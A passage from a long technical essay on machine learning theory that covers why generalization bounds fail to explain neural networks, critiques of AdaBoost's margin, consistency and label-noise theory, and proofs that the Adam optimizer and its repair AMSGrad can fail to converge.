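A standard bound limits the error on new data to the training error plus this quantity and a small correction. If the networks can match any labels, the complexity is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. The VC dimension gives no better bound. Uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model can change when one example changes, doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the network that scored 85.75% from the one that scored 9.78%.

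Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network of moderate size can easily memorize its training examples. Given $n$ distinct examples with $d$ inputs each, we can choose a direction $a$ in which the projections $z_i = a \cdot x_i$ all differ. We number the examples in increasing order of $z_i$ and choose thresholds with $b_1 < z_1 < b_2 < z_2 < \dots < b_n < z_n$. Hidden unit $j$ outputs $\max(a \cdot x - b_j, 0)$, so only the first $i$ units are nonzero on example $i$. We can therefore set the output weights in order, using each to fit its own example without changing the network's output on earlier ones. This takes $d$ parameters for the direction, $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights, or $2n + d$ in all. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, would require 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

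The explanation fails even with explicit penalties, because the networks mostly fitted random labels with the penalties on and did fairly well on true labels with them off. One exception was AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels when large weights were penalized. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (August 2026) likewise says that any account has to accommodate the observation that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though it does not have a simple model class.

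The experiment is weaker evidence against bounds that depend on the solution training finds, such as margin bounds. A network that has memorized random labels may have larger weights or narrower margins than one trained on true labels, and a bound could in principle reflect that difference. Zhang and colleagues found that existing bounds of this type didn't seem to explain the results either. They also found that kernel methods, close relatives of the support vector machine, could do well on small data sets without a regularization penalty, so the puzzle extends beyond neural networks.

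## Inconsistency and noise: the critiques of boosting

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the mid-1990s, combines many weak classifiers by a weighted vote. It often classifies every training example correctly early on, and its error on new data then keeps falling for hundreds of rounds. This raised the same puzzle that Zhang and colleagues raised two decades later by training neural networks on random labels. Theorists disputed the usual explanation, argued that AdaBoost cannot reach the lowest possible error if it runs for too long, and proved that a few wrong labels can ruin its accuracy.

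### How AdaBoost works

The base classifiers are usually decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and assign a label at each end point, or leaf. A tree with one question and two leaves is called a stump. Labels $y_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$. AdaBoost starts with a score $F_0(x) = 0$ for every input and equal weights $w_i = 1/n$ on the $n$ training examples. Each round $m$ then has five steps, which Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, set out as follows:

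1. Fit a base classifier $g_m$ to the weighted examples.
2. Add up the weights of the examples that $g_m$ gets wrong, which gives its weighted error $\varepsilon_m$.
3. Set its voting weight to $\alpha_m = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_m}{\varepsilon_m}$.
4. Add its vote to the score: $F_m = F_{m-1} + \alpha_m g_m$.
5. Multiply each $w_i$ by $e^{-\alpha_m y_i g_m(x_i)}$ and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

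The last step raises the weight of the examples that $g_m$ got wrong, so they count more in training the next classifier. After $M$ rounds, the prediction is the sign of $F_M(x)$.

In 2000 the statisticians Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani interpreted these steps as greedy minimization of the exponential loss,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-y_iF(x_i)} .$$

After $m-1$ rounds, each weight $w_i$ is proportional to that example's current loss. Adding $\alpha g$ to the score therefore multiplies the total loss by

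$$(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{-\alpha} + \varepsilon\, e^{\alpha},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the weighted error of $g$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives exactly the voting weight in step 3, and the factor becomes $2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$. This is below 1 whenever $g$ does better than guessing. With a weighted error of 40% in every round, the factor is 0.98. Every misclassified example contributes at least 1 to the sum, so training error can't exceed the average loss, and with 200 examples it must reach zero within 260 rounds.

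In practice, this interpretation made AdaBoost look like a way of estimating probabilities, because the score that minimizes the expected exponential loss is $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that $x$ has the label $+1$. It also meant that one could substitute another loss. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani's own LogitBoost uses the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-yF})$ in its usual form, which penalizes badly misclassified examples less. An example with $yF = -5$ has a loss of about 148 under the exponential loss and about 5 under the logistic.

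However, the loss alone cannot explain AdaBoost's accuracy. In a reply to Mease and Wyner, Freund and Schapire pointed out that once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying $F$ by a large constant brings the exponential loss as close to zero as one likes without changing any predictions.

### The margin explanation

Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee had offered a different explanation in 1998. They adapted the margin to voting by dividing the score by the total voting weight:

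$$\text{margin of } (x,y) = \frac{y\,F_M(x)}{\sum_m \alpha_m} .$$

This is the share of the vote for the right label minus the share for the wrong one, so an example that wins 70% of the vote has a margin of 0.4. Multiplying $F$ by a constant doesn't change it. They proved that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below $\theta$, plus a term of order

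$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\,\theta^2}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the base classifiers. The number of rounds doesn't appear. AdaBoost also tends to go on increasing the margins after the training error reaches zero, which would account for the continued improvement.

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, tested this explanation in 1999 with arc-gv, an algorithm he designed to maximize the minimum margin on the training set. It produced larger minimum margins than AdaBoost but made more errors on new data. Breiman limited both algorithms to trees with the same number of leaves so that $d$ would be comparable.

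Lev Reyzin and Schapire replied in 2006 that arc-gv's trees were nonetheless more complex, because they were deeper. The bound depends on both margins and complexity, so larger margins from more complex trees need not mean a lower error. This reply answers the objection to the bound but makes the bound less useful, because someone choosing between two algorithms would have to know how much added complexity offsets a given increase in margin. Freund and Schapire concede that the bounds are usually too loose for practical purposes.

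Kristin Bennett reran one of Mease and Wyner's simulations, in which no labels were wrong, and found a second awkward case. Larger trees had larger margins, but stumps were at least as accurate.

Breiman's critique rates level 1 on the uptake scale because it changed only explanations. People did not adopt arc-gv, which was less accurate than AdaBoost, and they had no reason to stop using AdaBoost just because its inventors might have misunderstood it. According to Mease and Wyner, statisticians largely ignored the margin theory anyway.

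### Consistency and early stopping

The second critique is that AdaBoost may not be consistent. Statisticians call the lowest possible error the Bayes risk,

$$L^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{p(X),\,1-p(X)\}\big],$$

which is 0.1 if an otherwise predictable label is wrong 10% of the time. If $L(g_n)$ is the error on new data of the classifier trained on $n$ random examples, consistency means that $L(g_n)$ approaches $L^*$ as $n$ grows, and universal consistency means that it does so for every source of data.

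AdaBoost may be inconsistent if run forever, because it can reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. Wenxin Jiang proved that with a single input feature, the resulting classifier agrees with the nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. Suppose a fraction $q$ of labels are flipped at random. The copied label and the new example's label are each wrong with probability $q$, so they disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. For $q = 0.1$, this gives an error of 18% instead of 10%, however much data one collects. Jiang did not prove this for two or more features.

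Stopping early avoids the problem. Jiang proved in 2004 that there is a good time to stop for each sample size if the inputs have a smooth enough distribution, but the proof does not identify that time. Tong Zhang and Bin Yu (2005) proved consistency for boosting with restricted step sizes and early stopping. Bartlett and Traskin, in *AdaBoost is Consistent*, then gave an explicit stopping rule for the unmodified algorithm. AdaBoost's error approaches the Bayes risk $L^*$ if the number of rounds grows without limit but no faster than $n^\nu$, for some $\nu$ below 1. They assume that $L^*$ is above zero, that the base classifiers have a finite VC dimension, and that combinations of them can bring the expected exponential loss as close as desired to its minimum over all functions. Trees with one more leaf than there are input features meet the last condition for every data distribution.

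The exponent comes from a trade-off between two errors. After $t$ rounds the score combines $t$ base classifiers, and the gap between its average loss on the training set and its expected loss can grow roughly as $\sqrt{t/n}$. To keep this gap small, $t$ must grow more slowly than $n$. But $t$ must still go to infinity, or the greedy steps never reach the minimum.

Practitioners can't read a stopping time off this result. With 10,000 examples, $\nu = 0.5$ gives 100 rounds and $\nu = 0.9$ gives about 4,000, and the theorem covers both. The guarantee is also empty at any realistic sample size. Let $R^*$ be the lowest possible expected exponential loss. Bartlett and Traskin's limit on how far the greedy steps remain from the best loss available to them is

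$$\frac{8}{(R^*)^{3/2}}\left(\ln\frac{\lambda_n^2 + (4/R^*)\,t}{\lambda_n^2}\right)^{-1/2},$$

where $\lambda_n$ grows like $\ln n$. With 10% of labels flipped, $R^* = 0.6$ and the factor in front is 17. The loss starts at 1, so this limit is uninformative until the logarithm exceeds 296, which takes more than $10^{100}$ rounds. What happens between about $n$ and $n^2$ rounds is also open. Beyond $n^2$, Jiang's results imply that AdaBoost fits every training label, at least for some base classifiers.

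### Simulations against the advice

By the mid-2000s, statisticians had drawn practical advice from the loss-minimization view and the theory around it. They recommended stopping early, keeping the trees small, shrinking each step by multiplying $\alpha_m$ by a constant such as 0.1, and using LogitBoost if the labels are noisy. Mease and Wyner tested this advice on artificial data. In their main simulation, each example had 20 features, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its class depended on whether the first five added up to more than 2.5. They flipped 10% of the labels, trained on 200 examples for 1,000 rounds, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

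| Advice | Comparison | Result after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Use stumps if the boundary is a sum of one-feature terms | Stumps against 8-leaf trees | Larger trees better in 96 runs, by 3.1 points on average |
| Use LogitBoost on noisy labels | LogitBoost against AdaBoost | AdaBoost better in 96 runs, by 3.1 points |
| Shrink each step | Steps multiplied by 0.1 against full steps | Full steps better in 95 runs, by 2.1 points |
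| Require a minimum number of examples in each leaf | At least 15 against no minimum | No minimum better in 67 runs, by 0.5 points |

When no labels were flipped, stumps beat the 8-leaf trees in 81 runs. The larger trees therefore did better because of the noise, contrary to the conventional wisdom that noise makes large trees more dangerous.

They also examined the claim that fitting every label rules out consistency. With 5,000 examples, five features and 256-leaf trees, AdaBoost fitted all the training labels, a tenth of which were wrong, and had an error of 10.5% on new data. The best possible error was 10%, and the nearest-neighbor rule would approach 18%. With several features, the region around a mislabeled example where AdaBoost copies the mistake can be tiny, whereas under the nearest-neighbor rule each of the $n$ examples controls about $1/n$ of the space.

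Stopping rules can also reduce accuracy if they monitor the wrong quantity. In the main simulation, the exponential loss on held-out data rose from the start, while the number of held-out mistakes kept falling. A rule based on the loss would have stopped training after one round.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani replied that the effect depends on carefully chosen circumstances. They reran the main simulation 20 times and found that stumps with shrinkage beat every other combination, including the unshrunken 8-leaf trees. Mease and Wyner answered that the shrunken stumps overfit and keep their advantage only if the user stops before about 600 rounds, and that nobody knows in advance when to stop. That objection has some merit, but a validation set gives a reasonable estimate of the stopping point.

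The case against LogitBoost is weaker than it looks in the table. Bennett tracked its training loss in the second of Mease and Wyner's two simulation models and found that after about 375 rounds its fixed step became too large to reduce the loss further. LogitBoost was competitive with AdaBoost until then, and its accuracy deteriorated only afterwards. Much of the apparent overfitting therefore came from the step size, which can be corrected.

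Bickel and Ritov (2008), in *Response to Mease and Wyner*, defended early stopping with an example of their own. They placed inputs on five concentric circles, assigned labels at random with probabilities that varied by location, and trained AdaBoost on 500 examples with 8-leaf trees. Its accuracy began to fall after some tens of rounds, and after 800 rounds it was only slightly better than the nearest-neighbor rule. Stopping when error on 200 held-out examples was lowest gave a decent classifier. But when they added eight irrelevant features, AdaBoost run indefinitely did as well as the version that stopped early. Mease and Wyner had expected this, because they consider overfitting mainly a problem of data with very few dimensions.

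The two sides' examples are compatible because unlimited boosting is harmless on some data and harmful on other data. No theorem lets a practitioner tell in advance which kind they have. Checking classification error on held-out examples works in both cases and takes little effort, and Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani agreed that one should choose a model by the loss that matters in the application. However, the simulations refute the stronger claim that AdaBoost must stop early to do well on noisy data.

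### Four examples that defeat every convex loss

People had noticed since 1996 that AdaBoost can do badly when labels are noisy, and they usually blamed the exponential loss for putting enormous weight on mislabeled examples. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that switching to a convex loss that puts less weight on those examples doesn't necessarily fix the problem.

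They consider any loss $\phi(yF(x))$ in which $\phi$ is convex, has a continuous slope, never increases, slopes downward at zero and approaches zero for large arguments. The exponential and logistic losses both qualify. The data set has four examples, two of them identical, and every true label is $+1$:

- one "large margin" example at $(1, 0)$
- one "puller" at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$
- two "penalizers" at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$

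Here $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The two base classifiers return the two coordinates, so the score is $F(x) = \alpha_1x_1 + \alpha_2x_2$. With $\alpha_2 = 0$ and any positive $\alpha_1$, its sign is correct for all four examples.

Now flip each label with probability $q$. An example with score $s$ has the expected loss

$$(1-q)\,\phi(s) + q\,\phi(-s) .$$

For the exponential loss this is lowest at $s = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which is 1.10 when $q = 0.1$. Above that score the loss rises, because the flipped copies count as confident mistakes. Ideally all four examples would score 1.10, but there are only two weights to adjust.

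The large-margin example's score is $\alpha_1$, so fitting that example keeps $\alpha_1$ close to 1.10. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the other three examples then get only about 0.011 from the first coordinate, far below their ideal score, and only $\alpha_2$ can change that. Each unit of $\alpha_2$ adds 0.05 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.01 from each penalizer's. At first this lowers the loss, which reaches its minimum at $\alpha_1 \approx 1.13$ and $\alpha_2 \approx 10.4$.

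| Example | Score with $\alpha_2 = 0$ | Score at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Puller | 0.011 | 0.53 |
| Penalizers (two) | 0.011 | −0.09 |
| Average expected loss | 0.893 | 0.864 |

The classifier with the lowest loss misclassifies both penalizers, which are half of the data. Without noise this would not happen, because the loss would not penalize a very large $\alpha_1$.

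Long and Servedio proved that for every such loss and every noise rate between 0 and 50%, some value of $\gamma$ produces this failure. Early stopping doesn't prevent it, because rotating the data can place the bad solution exactly along one coordinate, and the booster then moves there in its first round. Limiting the total voting weight in advance doesn't help either. In a second data set with a small enough $\gamma$, the loss is almost a straight line over all the scores the limit allows, so the booster puts all its weight on one coordinate and gets nearly half the examples wrong.

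They also ran an experiment on 100 data sets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 features, using base classifiers that output only $+1$ or $-1$. A simple majority vote of the features classified every example correctly before 10% of the labels were flipped. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, a variant with a still gentler loss. These failures are severe, though less extreme than 50% error, and this data was also constructed to cause them.

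Long and Servedio explain that the result doesn't contradict Bartlett and Traskin's theorem, which requires base classifiers rich enough to approximate any function. Weighted sums of two coordinates fall far short of that. They also describe a different kind of booster, based on branching programs, that can tolerate random label flips on the same data.

### Whether the linear model is to blame

In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue that most readers drew the wrong lesson from Long and Servedio's result. They designed a boosting algorithm that minimizes the same kinds of loss but can build several types of model, including linear classifiers, decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, the linear classifiers fell to 50% accuracy when $\gamma$ was small. The trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers reached the best possible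 predictions with every loss they tried, and a tree needed only one round of boosting.

The example above shows why. All the true labels are $+1$, so a constant score of 1.10 is ideal for every example, and a tree with no splits can produce it. If we add a mirror image of each point with the label $-1$, the linear problem is unchanged and a constant score no longer works, but a tree that splits on whether $x_1$ is positive still classifies every point correctly.

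This shows that a convex loss is not enough to cause the failure, but boosted trees may still be vulnerable to noise. Mansour and colleagues set generalization aside by training on every possible input. On real data, a flexible tree can isolate a single mislabeled example and memorize it.

In their appendix, Mansour and colleagues collect excerpts from dozens of papers that cite Long and Servedio. Most of the excerpts leave out the restriction to linear models, including one that reads "there is no convex loss that is robust to label noises". Mansour and colleagues say that only one paper, by Schapire, mentions the richness of the base classifiers, but their excerpts include at least two more that state a condition on the model, one of which Williamson co-wrote. They also chose the excerpts by hand, favoring prominent venues, so the collection cannot establish how common the omission is.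 It does show that papers often cited a theorem about a narrow class of models as a result about convex losses in general, much as readers of *Perceptrons* extended its proofs to all neural networks. *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), the reply, appeared at a leading conference fifteen years after the first version of the theorem.

### What people who boost trees do now

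Most people who use boosting today use gradient boosting, which Friedman published in 2001. It generalizes the greedy step to any differentiable loss $\ell$. Each round computes, for every example, the direction in which a change of score would reduce the loss fastest,

$$r_i = -\frac{\partial\, \ell(y_i, F(x_i))}{\partial F(x_i)},$$

fits a small tree $h$ to these values, and updates $F$ to $F + \nu h$. The constant $\nu$ is the shrinkage factor, unrelated to the exponent in Bartlett and Traskin's rule. XGBoost, a popular library that Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin described in 2016, also uses second derivatives and penalizes complex trees. For two-class problems its classifier minimizes the logistic loss by default and multiplies each step by 0.3. It stops early only if the user asks it to.

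Gradient boosting came directly from the loss-minimization view of AdaBoost, so theory did change the default here. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani said in a reply to Mease and Wyner that this view had allowed them to move on from both AdaBoost and LogitBoost to something better. But the change came from a reinterpretation of AdaBoost that made new algorithms possible, not from any of the three critiques.

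Shrinkage came from experiments. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani justified it in 2000 with "the evidence so far", which indicated that smaller steps gave higher accuracy if there were enough of them. The theory relating tiny steps to a penalty on the total voting weight came in 2004. Friedman also reported in 2002 that training each tree on a random subsample of the data improved accuracy in most of his tests, but wrote that the reason was "not clear".

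Early stopping is harder to attribute. The R package gbm offered stopping rules in 2005, before Bartlett and Traskin's theorem, and those rules used the data at hand instead of a power of $n$. Jiang's earlier work on boosting forever may have encouraged these rules, but neural network researchers also had a habit of stopping early, and stopping early saves computation. Roman Lutz won a prediction contest in 2006 using LogitBoost with stumps, small steps and early stopping. He chose his stopping point with the help of cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, and stopped before the cross-validated error reached its minimum. The consistency critique therefore rates level 2, an optional setting, with weak attribution.

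The noise critique rates level 1. It prompted much research on non-convex losses and noise-tolerant boosters, but the main libraries kept their convex losses. Logistic loss had replaced exponential loss as the usual choice partly because of worries about noise, but this happened before Long and Servedio's 2008 theorem, which applies to both losses. Practitioners had a good reason to keep using convex losses, whether or not they knew it, because they were boosting trees. XGBoost's default depth of six allows up to 64 leaves per tree, enough to meet the richness condition in Bartlett and Traskin's theorem for data with up to 63 features.

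## A proof that the optimizer Adam can fail to converge

Long and Servedio's theorem hardly affected people who boost trees, because it covered linear models, whereas the best-known critique of Adam applies to the settings that nearly everyone uses. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first presented in 2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar found an error in the original proof that Adam converges. They then proved that the claim itself was false, because for any of the usual settings there is a simple problem on which Adam ends up far from the solution. They also offered a repaired optimizer that takes little effort to try.

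### Adam's update and the error in its proof

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014. For each parameter it keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and another, $v$, of past squared gradients:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon} .$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ lets a parameter with small gradients move about as fast as one with large gradients. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly the averages forget. At the usual defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, $m$ reflects roughly the last ten gradients and $v$ roughly the last thousand. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only early in training.)

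Kingma and Ba stated their convergence result in terms of regret. At each step $t$ the learner picks a point $x_t$ and then incurs a loss $f_t(x_t)$, for example the loss on the next batch of data. Regret compares the total with that of the best fixed point in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

In this setting, convergence means that the average regret $R_T/T$ goes to zero.

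Their proof had to bound a sum of the form

$$\sum_t (x_t-x^*)^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{v_t}}{\eta_t}-\frac{\sqrt{v_{t-1}}}{\eta_{t-1}}\right),$$

where $x^*$ is the best fixed point. If no bracket is negative, one can replace every squared distance by the largest possible one. The brackets then cancel in a chain and leave only the last term, which grows like $\sqrt{T}$, slowly enough for the average to vanish. But a bracket is negative whenever $v$ falls fast enough, and $v$ does fall after a large gradient because Adam forgets. As Reddi and colleagues point out, plain gradient descent doesn't have this problem. Neither does AdaGrad, an older optimizer that averages all past squared gradients equally.

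### The example worked through

Reddi and colleagues turned this error into a counterexample with one parameter $x$, restricted to values between $-1$ and $1$. The losses are linear, with slopes that repeat in a cycle of three. With slopes $3, -1, -1$, the losses in each cycle add up to $x$, so the best constant value of $x$ is $-1$ and the worst is $+1$.

Take $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, so that each step is the current slope divided by $\sqrt{v}$. Write $a$ for the large slope. After many cycles $v$ settles into a repeating pattern of three values:

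$$V_1 = \frac{a^2+\beta_2+\beta_2^2}{1+\beta_2+\beta_2^2}, \qquad V_2 = \frac{a^2\beta_2+\beta_2^2+1}{1+\beta_2+\beta_2^2}, \qquad V_3 = \frac{a^2\beta_2^2+\beta_2+1}{1+\beta_2+\beta_2^2}.$$

The table gives the result for $a = 3$. Adam moves against the scaled gradient, so a negative total moves $x$ toward $+1$.

| Slope | $v$ at $\beta_2 = 0.1$ | Scaled gradient | $v$ at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | Scaled gradient |
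|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 1.05 | 3.67 | 1.57 |
| −1 | 1.72 | −0.76 | 3.67 | −0.52 |
| −1 | 1.07 | −0.97 | 3.66 | −0.52 |
| Total | | −0.68 | | 0.52 |

At $\beta_2 = 0.1$, the large gradient raises $v$ and so shrinks its own step. By the next step, little of that increase remains, so the two small gradients are scaled down only slightly. Adam drifts to $+1$ and stays near it. The total loss there is 2 higher per cycle than at $-1$, an average regret of two thirds per step.

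At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ barely changes within a cycle, so all three gradients shrink by about the same factor and Adam drifts in the correct direction unless the large slope $a$ is between 2 and about 2.00075. In that range Adam still fails, but its average regret, $2(a-2)/3$, is at most about 0.0005 per step.

A high $\beta_2$ gives less protection on longer cycles. Reddi and colleagues simulated a cycle of 101 steps with one slope of 1,010 and a hundred of $-10$. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, Adam again went to $+1$, where the average regret is about 0.2 per step. Extending the calculation above to 101 steps gives a drift toward $+1$ at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ too, but toward $-1$, the correct direction, at 0.9997. Adam does badly when a rare large gradient slightly outweighs many small ones and the gaps between large gradients are long enough for $v$ to decay.

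Their main theorem generalizes this. For any constants with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is a sequence of convex losses on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. The usual settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ easily meet this condition, since $\sqrt{0.999}$ is about 0.9995. The proof repeats a cycle of one slope of $C$ followed by $C-1$ slopes of $-1$, and it needs a $C$ of about 490 for $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and about 42,600 for $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Adam can also fail on shorter cycles, such as the 101-step example. A second theorem shows that it can fail when the losses are drawn at random, so shuffling the data does not fix the problem.

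### AMSGrad and the error in its proof

The repair, AMSGrad, replaces $v_t$ in the update by the largest value so far:

$$\hat v_t = \max(\hat v_{t-1},\, v_t).$$

AMSGrad's $\hat v$ never falls, so the brackets in the proof are never negative. In the three-step example with $\beta_2 = 0.1$, $\hat v$ stays at 8.21 and the scaled gradients become 1.05, −0.35 and −0.35. Their sum is 0.35, so $x$ moves toward $-1$, as it should. Reddi and colleagues proved that AMSGrad's average regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ for convex losses with bounded gradients. Their proof assumes that $\beta_1$ decreases over time, but users normally keep it constant.

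This proof also contained an error. Its bound includes a factor $1/(1-\beta_{1,t})$, which changes from step to step because $\beta_1$ does. Reddi and colleagues had replaced this factor with its largest value, which is safe only if the terms it multiplies are positive. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) calculated the first two terms for Reddi and colleagues' 101-step sequence and found that the first was positive but the second was negative. The same mistake appears in Kingma and Ba's proof and in three later papers. Tran and Le posted their correction on 7 April 2019, and twelve days later Reddi and colleagues posted a revised proof with a bound that is larger by a constant factor. The revision preserved AMSGrad's guarantee, but for about a year its users, like Adam's, had been relying on an invalid proof.

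The guarantee covers only convex losses, and neural network losses aren't convex. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, built a non-convex problem on which AMSGrad fails. The loss is $xw^2/2$, where $w$ is the parameter and $x$ is 1 or $-1.1$ with equal probability. The average loss has its maximum at $w = 0$, so a good optimizer should move away from zero. But a plain gradient step with learning rate 0.2 multiplies $w$ by either 0.8 or 1.22. One step of each kind multiplies $w$ by 0.976, so over many steps $w$ shrinks toward the maximum. AMSGrad behaves much the same way once $\hat v$ stops changing.

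In simulations with 2,000 runs, both Adam and AMSGrad went to the maximum without momentum ($\beta_1 = 0$). With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, AMSGrad still went to the maximum, while Adam reached neither the maximum nor a minimum. The example is as artificial as the one against Adam, and it depends on a learning rate that stays large. Still, it means that someone training a neural network could not assume AMSGrad was safer than Adam.

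### Choosing the settings before or after the problem

The proof starts with fixed values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and then constructs a problem on which Adam fails to converge. According to *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), practitioners work in the opposite order, starting with a data set and a model and then tuning $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

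Plain gradient descent shows how much it matters whether the learning rate or the loss is chosen first. On the loss $x^2$, it fails at a learning rate of 1 but works at any lower positive rate. On the loss $cx^2$, someone who already knows the learning rate $\eta$ can cause the same failure by choosing $c = 1/\eta$. But if $c$ is chosen first, any positive $\eta$ below $1/c$ works. So every fixed learning rate fails on some problem, even though each of these problems has a learning rate that works.

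Zhang and colleagues proved a statement of the second kind for Adam. Suppose that the data come in $n$ batches, that the gradients change smoothly, and that the gradients of single batches don't grow out of proportion to the overall gradient. If $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$ and $\beta_2$ is above a threshold that depends on the problem, Adam then converges to a region around points where the overall gradient is zero. It reaches the points themselves if every batch's gradient is also zero there, which is plausible for networks large enough to fit all their training data. A high $\beta_2$ helps, as in the three-step example, because $v$ hardly changes from one batch to the next, so every batch gets about the same scaling.

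They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, trying 2,500 combinations of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ on each dataset. When $\beta_2$ was high, nearly every $\beta_1$ gave a low training loss. When both were low, the loss was about 1.4 times as high.

The guarantee is too weak to justify the default settings. In the extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a threshold for $\beta_2$ that approaches 1 like $1 - 1/n^5$, up to a constant, where $n$ is the number of batches. CIFAR-10 split into batches of 128 gives $n = 391$, and $391^5$ is about $9 \times 10^{12}$. Unless the constant is very large, $\beta_2$ would have to be within about a trillionth of 1 for the guarantee to apply. They do not claim that the fifth power is optimal, and their experiments suggest that much lower values of $\beta_2$ suffice.

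The argument about order is weaker for the many people who never tune $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and use 0.9 and 0.999 on whatever problem comes next. They fix the settings before the problem, as in Reddi and colleagues' theorem. Reddi and colleagues had already granted that settings chosen for each problem could avoid the failure, but they objected that this might require separate values for every parameter, which would defeat the purpose of an adaptive optimizer. The later theorem answers that objection well, because it needs only one $\beta_1$ and one $\beta_2$ for the whole model. Whether the defaults are safe for people who don't tune depends on how often real training problems resemble the counterexample, which neither proof addresses.

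The 2022 theorem also implies that $\beta_2$ should be higher when batches are small, since smaller batches mean a larger $n$. Zhang and colleagues collect several later experiments with language models that are consistent with this. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best $\beta_2$ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64, 0.99 at 512 and 0.95 at 2,048 and above. Porian and colleagues reported in 2024 that a higher $\beta_2$ was essential for small batches, and noted that this matched the theorem. But one could reach the same rule without any theory, because small batches give noisy squared gradients, and noisy quantities need longer averaging.

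### A counterexample for every setting

In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty's *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* returned to the original order and removed the condition $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$. It shows that for all $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ in $[0, 1)$ and any $\varepsilon$, Adam has nonzero average regret on the three-step cycle with slopes $2+\delta, -1, -1$, if $\delta$ is small enough. These slopes never exceed 3, whereas the earlier proof needs ever larger slopes as $\beta_2$ approaches 1.

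When the large slope is exactly 2, the slopes in a cycle sum to zero, and so do the three values that $m$ settles into. Only the first of these values is positive. It occurs right after the large slope, when $v$ is highest, so Adam divides it by a larger number than the two negative values. The sum of the divided values is therefore negative, and $x$ drifts toward $+1$. Raising the large slope slightly above 2 makes $-1$ the best point, but a small enough increase doesn't reverse the drift. The same failure occurs if the slopes come in random order.

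Their formulas also show how large the failure can be. The table gives the range of large slopes for which Adam with $\varepsilon = 0$ drifts the wrong way on this cycle.

| $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Failure for slopes from 2 to about | Highest average regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9.87 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 2.040 | 0.027 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 2.00075 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.0027 | 0.0018 |
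| 0.9 | 0.999 | 2.00005 | 0.00004 |

With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2$ near 1, the width of the range is about $\tfrac34(1-\beta_2)$. Momentum narrows it further by spreading the large gradient over later steps, when $v$ is lower. The theorem covers every setting, but this failure is negligible at the defaults. The 101-step cycle gives more reason for concern about those settings.

Heilman and Mohanty extend the result to several related optimizers, including AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a step separate from the gradient, and Muon, a newer optimizer for matrices of weights. With a single parameter, Muon uses only the sign of $m$, so the three steps in each cycle are equally long. At $\beta_1 = 0.9$, one step goes in the right direction and two go in the wrong one whenever the large slope is between 2 and 2.011.

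They also found problems in the other half of Zhang and colleagues' paper, which gives an example on which Adam diverges to infinity if $\beta_2$ is too low. The example's loss functions are discontinuous except for one choice of a constant, and the proof does not seem to cover every combination of settings that it should. Heilman and Mohanty consider both problems fixable. Including this case, people have found fault with published proofs about Adam or its repair three times, and ordinary users of Adam would not have noticed any of these faults.

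### What practitioners did

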